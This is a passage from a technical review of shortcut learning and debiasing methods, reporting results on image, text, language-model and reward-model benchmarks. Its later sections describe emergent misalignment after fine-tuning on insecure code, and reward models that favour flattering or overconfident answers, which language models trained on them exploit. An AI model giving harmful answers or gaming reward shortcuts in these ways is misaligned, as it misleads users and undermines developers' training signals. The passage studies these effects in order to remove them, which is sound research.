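These tests all used cues that appear in every image and predict the label correctly at least 95% of the time. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker ones. It defines a cue's "magnitude" as how far the distribution of labels among examples with the cue differs from the distribution in the whole data set, which is close to predictivity. It defines "prevalence" as the share of examples that contain a cue whose magnitude exceeds some threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 100% in the usual benchmarks but only 8% in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores.

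The next table gives their results for coloured digits. The first three rows show accuracy on conflicting images, and the last row shows overall accuracy.

| Training data | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Learning from Failure, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly predictive colours in most images | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Highly predictive colours in few images | 85.2% | 58.0% | 90.6% |
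| Less predictive colours in few images | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.0% |
| No shortcut | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

Learning from Failure helped against the strong, widespread cue but did considerable harm in the other cases. When the cue was rare, standard training needed little correction, and accuracy was more than 20 points lower with Learning from Failure than with standard training.

Kuang and colleagues trace the harm to images without any biased cue. When these are the majority, the reference network learns them from the digit's shape. Its loss on them becomes small, so the method gives them little weight when training the corrected network, even though they could best teach the core feature.

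Their repair scrambles the image patches shown to the reference network, which destroys the digit's shape but leaves its colour. Because the network can no longer learn the core feature, its losses depend mainly on the shortcut. The repair requires knowing what kind of property the core feature is, but not what the shortcut is. It was less successful on the corrupted photographs. When the cue was highly predictive but appeared in few images, the repaired method scored 54.8%, compared with 47.7% for the original method and 55.9% for standard training.

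As Kuang and colleagues made the colours more predictive, the accuracy of Learning from Failure first rose and then fell. One would expect this if a weak cue is hard for the reference network to isolate and a very strong one leaves too few conflicting images. When they made the cue more prevalent, accuracy generally kept rising.

### Predictivity and availability varied separately

Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could set a cue's predictivity and availability independently. Each example had a core value and a shortcut value, drawn from overlapping bell curves for the two classes. The sign of the core value matched the class 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut value matched it less often. They multiplied each value by an amplification factor, spread it across 100 inputs and added the results.

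Because the two values were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance of the network} - \text{reliance of the best classifier},$$

where reliance compares how closely the decisions follow the shortcut with how closely they follow the core feature. When both features were equally predictive, deep networks preferred the one with more amplification. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, networks showed a bias towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

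The same result held for simple images of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the shortcut and core values. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a standard image network relied too much on the circle, even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

#### Why the effect needs a nonlinear network

Linear networks showed little bias on the same data, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. One such unit is the ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise.

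Hermann and colleagues explain this by using the neural tangent kernel to calculate how the learned function responds to a small change in one feature's amplification. In a linear network, the function has one component, so the change multiplies the whole output by a constant and leaves every decision the same. In a ReLU network, the function has two components, and the change multiplies them by different factors, so the decisions can shift.

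For the ReLU network, they prove that the shortcut has more influence than the core feature when

$$a_s\mu_s > a_c\mu_c.$$

Here $a$ is a feature's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance from the class average to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04. The model therefore favors the 85% feature if its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. A feature that is right 60% of the time would need about 5 times the amplification of the 90% feature. The proof uses a simplified kernel and shows which feature the model favors, but not by how much.

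A linear model can still favour a shortcut because of its size, as Puli and colleagues' model did. That model could fit every training example, however, whereas Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap, as in Alavi's noisy model.

#### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues also changed the availability of the background in Waterbirds while keeping its predictivity fixed. Accuracy on conflicting images improved when they enlarged the bird, and when they deleted patches of the background, removed its colour, blurred it or added noise to it. A designer who can alter a cue's appearance can therefore reduce reliance on it without collecting conflicting images. They did not apply any removal methods to these backgrounds, so the experiments don't show whether the more available ones would have been harder to remove.

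### Which kind of strength matters

Low presence makes a shortcut harder to detect, as the eyeglasses and the rare colours show. Once someone has found the shortcut, discarding the few examples that carry it and training a new network would be enough to correct it. High predictivity makes a shortcut easier to detect, because the images that conflict with it stand out, but harder to correct, because there are few of those images.

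*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) reports similar evidence about predictivity in reading comprehension. BiDAF, a question-answering network, scored 69% on questions that require recognising a paraphrase when all its training questions also required this. Its score fell as the share of training questions with a shortcut rose. In one example, once that share passed 70%, the network matched only the type of answer, such as a date for a question beginning with "when".

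The studies disagree about availability. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) found that shortcuts that were easier to learn were also easier to correct. They trained language models on questions that several shortcuts could answer, then tested them on questions where only one worked. When the models had to find the answer in a passage, they mostly looked in the first sentence. They relied less on choosing the sentence most similar to the question or a phrase of the right type.

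Shinoda and colleagues compared how easy the shortcuts were to learn by estimating how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers to a model that learns as it receives them. On a multiple-choice exam data set, one model needed about 520 bits when a single word gave away the answer, and 4,160 when the answer was the option that shared the most words with the passage and question.

They then varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut failed, to find the share at which a model did equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. This share was smaller for shortcuts that were easier to learn. Changing the share was not enough to stop the models from learning the harder shortcuts.

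This could mean that subtle shortcuts are harder to remove, but the questions may also differ in difficulty. A question may be harder for any reader when the answer is not in the sentence most similar to the question, so a model could do worse on such questions without using the shortcut. The position of the answer probably affects difficulty less. Changing only the cue in each question would separate the two explanations.

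## Evidence from natural images, text and language models

Researchers did not plant the shortcuts in ordinary photographs and text, so they have no complete list of them and no record of how strong each one is. They can test only the shortcuts they have thought of, usually with a separate test set for each. These tests can show whether correcting one known shortcut changed the effect of another, but not which shortcut was strongest at the start, because accuracy on each test set also depends on how hard its images or sentences are. A shortcut that remains after a correction may be the strongest one, or just one that the method could not change.

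### Watermark, texture and background in ImageNet

Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, also studied the three ImageNet shortcuts from the Sebra tests: watermark, texture and background. The watermarks on carton photographs in the training set are in Chinese and usually name a carton factory or a contact person. No carton photograph in the validation set has one. Li and colleagues added a watermark to every validation image and measured the drop in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the rise in accuracy on cartons, which they call the carton gap.

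They tested texture with artistic renditions and with photographs repainted in the styles of paintings. For the background, they compared accuracy on objects placed in scenes from their own class and in random scenes.

Li and colleagues then corrected one shortcut at a time by editing the training images. They trained only the network's last layer, so its features stayed fixed. In the table, the carton gap is a rise in accuracy and every other figure is a drop, so smaller numbers are always better.

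| Training images edited | Watermark, all classes | Carton gap | Transferred styles | Artistic renditions | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

Correcting either texture or background raised the carton gap from 30 to 36 points. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the watermark, which both edits leave visible and can make more noticeable. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the rise is just three images. Over all classes, the watermark's effect changed by half a point or less. Background reliance increased by half a point after the texture edits, or about 20 images. These results are much weaker evidence of a Whac-A-Mole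 effect than those from UrbanCars.

The two watermark measures can rank networks differently. A network trained in full on images with transferred styles had a larger carton gap than a standard network (52 points versus 40), but a smaller drop in accuracy over all classes (17.3 points versus 26.7). The drop over all classes probably reflects more than the shortcut. In the standard network, the watermark raised the average predicted probability of "carton" by only 7.6 percentage points, so much of the lost accuracy may come from the watermark hiding part of the object.

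Correcting all three shortcuts together reduced every gap. A single last layer trained on all the edits also had smaller gaps than standard training on all five measures, so the improvement didn't depend on the separate layers of Last Layer Ensemble. The single layer's carton gap was 18 points.

The methods that infer shortcuts from a reference model had little effect here. Learning from Failure, JTT and DebiAN changed every gap except the carton gap by one point or less. EIIL reduced the carton gap to 24 points, but increased the watermark's effect over all classes to 33.5 points and lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 71.6%. Most of these methods removed too little to tell which shortcut they would remove first.

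#### Larger pretrained models

Li and colleagues also tested models trained on far more images. SEER trained on about 1 billion Instagram images and SWAG on about 3.6 billion, while CLIP learned to match images with captions from the web. The models within each pair or group in the next table share a network design.

| Design and training | Carton gap | Artistic renditions | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|
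| RegNet, ImageNet only | 32 | 52.4 | 6.4 |
| RegNet, SEER, whole network fine-tuned | 18 | 50.4 | 7.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 26 | 50.4 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG, last layer only | 18 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG, whole network fine-tuned | 24 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet only | 34 | 53.2 | 6.5 |
| ViT-L, CLIP, no ImageNet training | 12 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

More data helped most with artistic renditions, probably in part because web images include many drawings and paintings. Its effect on background reliance varied. With SWAG's features, training only the last layer nearly doubled the background gap, while fine-tuning the whole network made it smaller than with ImageNet alone. The remaining shortcuts depended on both the model's earlier training and how the researchers adapted it to ImageNet.

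CLIP reduced all three gaps but still did better on cartons when they had a watermark. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web data set used to train some versions of CLIP, so adding images from the same source might not remove this shortcut.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training slightly changes each training input in whichever way most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed input. It should weaken cues that a small change can reverse, but a cue with large numerical values can survive. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied this in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, using a linear regression with core and spurious features as separate inputs.

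Reliance on the spurious features rose when they limited the total change across all inputs (the $\ell_1$ norm) or its Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm). When they instead limited the change to each input (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), reliance rose only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

A short calculation suggests why. For a linear model with weights $w$, the largest error that an attacker can cause with a change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ is

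$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|y-w\cdot(x+\delta)| = |y-w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

The last term acts as a penalty on the weights. Its form depends on the limit:

- With a limit on total change, $\|w\|_*$ is the largest single weight, so the model can lower the penalty by moving some weight from the core feature to a correlated shortcut.
- With a limit on Euclidean length, it is the length of the weight vector. As in ridge regression, dividing the weight between correlated inputs lowers the penalty.
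- With a limit on each input, it is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso. Dividing the weight between inputs of equal scale saves nothing, but a larger input needs less weight to have the same effect.

Suppose the core feature determines the target exactly and has variance 1, and the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature. An ordinary lasso would give the shortcut no weight until the shortcut's scale was about 1.11 times the core feature's. Above that, the lasso would put weight on the shortcut first if the penalty were strong enough.

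This is close to the outcome Zhao and colleagues feared, if "strong" means large in scale. Moayeri and colleagues also show that spurious correlations can make a model more robust to attacks when they still hold in the test data. Testing only on attacked images from the original source could therefore favour a model that uses the shortcut.

### Markers on medical images

Text and markers on X-rays are natural shortcuts that researchers can remove. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes networks trained to recognise frontal views of the chest. A network trained on the original images did significantly worse when the researchers removed the text from the test images. Networks trained on images without text did well whether the researchers covered the text with boxes or filled it in to match its surroundings.

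Removing a marker can also create a new shortcut. In *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning*, the task was to tell left knees from right ones. Nearly every image had a marker naming the side, and the marker's position also depended on the side, so the position of a black rectangle covering it would still have been a clue. The researchers instead cropped the training images to remove both the marker and its position.

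These results concern a single kind of marker. They don't show how removing it affects accuracy at other hospitals, where a network might still rely on differences in scanners or in how staff position patients.

### Word overlap in language inference

In language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In MNLI, the usual training set, hypotheses that share most of their words with the premise are often entailed. Models learn this cue, and the HANS test set measures how much it misleads them.

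Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, but only half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

HANS also tests grammar, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies on overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared HANS with a set of MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. On non-entailment pairs, the language model RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% in HANS and 93.6% in the MNLI set. The HANS pairs often depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and words like "probably". A training method could therefore raise a HANS score by teaching more grammar, without reducing reliance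 on overlap.

#### A shortcut that the task needs

Joshi and colleagues argue that overlap is a different kind of cue from, say, a director's name in a film review. They distinguish the two with two probabilities. For a cue and a label $y$,

$$\text{necessity}=P(\text{label changes if the cue is changed}\mid\text{cue present, label } y),$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=P(\text{label becomes } y\text{ if the cue is added}\mid\text{cue absent, label not } y).$$

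A director's name has low sufficiency and low necessity, because changing it doesn't change whether a review is positive. Word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis has low sufficiency but high necessity. If "The actor paid the doctor" becomes "The teacher paid the doctor", the overlap falls and the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. Any correct model has to compare the words in the two sentences, so it will respond to overlap to some extent.

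To test the difference, Joshi and colleagues added an irrelevant cue to MNLI by putting two exclamation marks at the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of which were labelled "neutral". They then used iterative nullspace projection to remove either the exclamation marks or the overlap from RoBERTa's features. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on the main task. After about 300 rounds of removing overlap, linear probes were much worse at detecting it, but accuracy on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments had also fallen sharply.

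This result probably arose because the features that revealed overlap also carried information needed to compare the sentences. Kumar and colleagues showed that nullspace projection can damage the core feature when the cue is correlated with the label, but that can't easily explain the result here, because Joshi and colleagues balanced the training data so that neither cue was related to the label.

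Balancing the data also made the exclamation marks much harder to read from the network's features, but left overlap as easy to read as before. In another test, networks trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. Low-overlap entailments often need general knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold, which the networks had not learned from the high-overlap pairs.

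A procedure that removes the exclamation marks but leaves the overlap has kept the stronger cue, which may be the right result. Removing overlap until no probe can detect it would destroy the model's ability to do the task.

#### Methods tested on HANS

Several methods in this table use prior knowledge of the overlap cue. Reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation each start with a model trained only on hand-made features describing the words the two sentences share. They then train the main model to depend less on what the first model can already predict.

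| Method | Standard training in the same comparison | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 61.5% | 69.2% | 7.7 |
| Product of experts | 61.5% | 67.9% | 6.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 61.5% | 69.1% | 7.6 |
| MiMu | 61.5% | 70.7% | 9.2 |
| DBR | 62.4% | 68.6% | 6.2 |
| All 12 types of rewrite | 59.0% | 64.7% | 5.7 |
| Rewrites chosen by three methods | 59.0% | 62.3–62.8% | 3.3–3.8 |

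MiMu did best without any information about overlap. Its margin over reweighting is only 1.5 points, though, and Zhao and colleagues took the scores of the three rival methods from an earlier paper. They also report only the overall HANS score, not the accuracy on each of the two kinds of pairs. If standard training and MiMu both got 99% of the entailments right, accuracy on the other pairs rose from 24% with standard training to about 42% with MiMu, so overlap would still mislead MiMu on most of them.

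MiMu's second Transformer, with its random mask and aligned attention, helped more on text than on images. The first Transformer alone scored 65.5% on HANS, so each stage added 4 to 5 points. Masking a fifth of the words' attention weights may weaken the word-overlap shortcut more than it weakens a background shortcut, since hiding even a few words changes how many the two sentences appear to share.

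The same model did less well on PAWS, where the task is to decide whether two questions that share most of their words mean the same thing. MiMu raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 23.2% to 54.6% but reduced it on pairs with the same meaning from 85.2% to 69.8%. It answered "different" more often for both kinds of pairs, which accounts for part of the improvement. Reweighting came close to MiMu on pairs with different meanings (50.6%) and did much better on pairs with the same meaning (89.2%).

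In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress the strongest cues first. DBR finds the words that contribute most to a model's prediction and trains a second model on those words alone. The more confident the second model is about an example, the more likely DBR is to mask those words, and it penalises the main model if masking them changes its prediction. This raised the score on HANS and raised accuracy from 77.0% to 78.8% on MNLI-hard, whose pairs a model cannot classify from the hypothesis alone. Reducing one shortcut therefore did not increase the other here. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 84.5%.

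The last two rows of the table come from Alavi, who used 12 types of rewrites to change supposedly irrelevant properties of the sentences. Using all 12 did slightly better than choosing among them with either version of PEEL or with a learned editor. The version of PEEL that looks for shortcuts in the model's mistakes confirmed only features of writing style. HANS tested the overlap shortcut, so this search probably found weak cues and missed a stronger one. A designer who already has a safe set of edits may do better by using all of them than by deciding which shortcuts matter.

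Small differences in HANS scores between studies mean little, because even the starting scores vary. With standard training, BERT averaged about 56% in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, 5 or 6 points below the starting scores for MiMu and DBR, which also use BERT.

### Language models

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of larger language models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Models of that period still used word overlap as a shortcut in language inference and question answering. Larger models were not generally less prone to shortcuts, and several studies found them more prone, perhaps because they learn more from the examples, including any misleading patterns.

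#### Removing a spurious direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can add a shortcut that affects a model's behavior far outside the training task. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this effect as a shortcut because every training example combines the coding task with the same malicious persona.

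Their method, GRASP, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, storing the changes to its weights in separate matrices.
2. Find the strongest pattern in each matrix, given by its first pair of singular vectors, $u$ and $v$. Then discard the fine-tuned weights.
3. Fine-tune again from the original model, removing this pattern from every gradient $g$:

$$g' = g - (u^\top g\,v)\,uv^\top.$$

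The original model keeps whatever it already represented along this direction, but fine-tuning can no longer add to it.

The method assumes that the spurious pattern is the strongest one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, apart from an error that shrinks with more data, the match between the pattern found and the true spurious pattern is at least

$$1-\frac{2m}{a\sqrt r},$$

where $a$ is the strength of the spurious pattern, $m$ the strength of the average task gradient and $r$ the number of directions over which the task is spread. If $a$ is five times $m$ and the task has 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If $a$ equals $m$ and the task has four, the guarantee is zero. GRASP is therefore designed to remove a dominant shortcut and gives no guarantee for a weaker one.

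In the test with insecure code, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning. With GRASP, none were after either two or three passes through the data, and the model kept 98% of its performance on the coding task.

A version that used labelled answers to find the direction was less reliable. It reduced misalignment to 0.6% after one pass, but misalignment rose to 3.3% after a second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think that fine-tuning had encoded the persona along new directions. The model had also learned less of the coding task after one pass (78.8%, compared with 93.6% after two), so part of the early success may be due to shorter training. Either way, a strong shortcut can return after a procedure has removed one direction that represents it.

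They also tested deleting the direction from the activations of a smaller model after fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. This reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions, and its score for following the training task fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% and left the task score unchanged.

In a third test, the training data were financial posts from Reddit, mostly by right-leaning writers. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 33.6% to 47.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 39.7% with GRASP, so nearly half of the shift remained. GRASP removed only one pattern from each matrix, so other patterns may have caused the remaining shift.

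#### Training against shortcut reasoning

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) detects shortcuts from the gradients of individual training examples. Its method, SART, gives less weight to an example if its gradient does not point in a direction that helps on validation data, or if most of the gradient comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. SART also removes parts of these gradients.

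In one of the three tasks, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. Across the tasks, accuracy on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer rose from 19.4% with standard training to 87.9% with reweighting and gradient changes combined. Reweighting alone reached 40.1% and changing the gradients alone reached 40.5%, so most of the gain required both.

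These tests used a network with only 3.2 million parameters and one planted shortcut per task. The validation data followed the true rule throughout, which gave SART an indirect signal about which rule to favor. The results therefore don't show which of several shortcuts SART would remove first, or how well it would work in a large language model.

### Reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of answers to score new ones. Reward models pick up shortcuts, such as giving higher scores to long, confident or flattering answers. Correcting one shortcut changes how much reward the language model can get from the others.

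Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by subtracting a length penalty from the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter language model. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence in them. Its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but not on multiple-choice questions, where it stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

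This can happen even if the reward gives confidence the same weight as before. In the standard theory, training makes an answer $y$ more likely in proportion to $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation $c$, and the reward gives them weights $a$ and $b$. Training then shifts their averages by

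$$\text{length: } \frac{a+cb}{\beta},\qquad \text{confidence: } \frac{b+ca}{\beta}.$$

Let $a = \beta = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with $c = -0.5$, the two effects on confidence cancel, and removing the reward for length makes confidence rise by 0.5. If longer answers tend to be more confident, with $c = 0.5$, the same correction reduces the shift in confidence from 1 to 0.5. Whether correcting one bias worsens another can therefore depend on how the two are correlated in the model's own answers.

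This also makes substitution hard to detect. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the language model then produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can look identical on the fixed set, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution and overcorrection. They recommend using the corrected reward to train the language model or select its answers, then measuring several biases in the resulting answers.

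*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured several biases in five reward models. To test for length bias, it compared a wrong answer to a maths question with a short correct answer and a long correct one. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and this appears to have reversed it.

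Fein and colleagues then removed one direction per bias from the models' features. They computed each direction as the difference between the average features of answers with and without the relevant property. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. Preferences for flattering answers and for the writing styles of particular language models were harder to remove, because no single direction captured them well. The biases that remained had more complicated representations and were not necessarily the strongest.

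Correcting two biases together can reduce both. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a method with separate penalties for length and flattery. Correcting only length gave the lowest correlation between length and reward, and correcting only flattery gave the best results on tests of flattery. Correcting both improved on the uncorrected model in each respect and gave the highest overall score on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models. These tests evaluate only the reward model, so they don't rule out that a language model trained on its scores would replace one bias with another.
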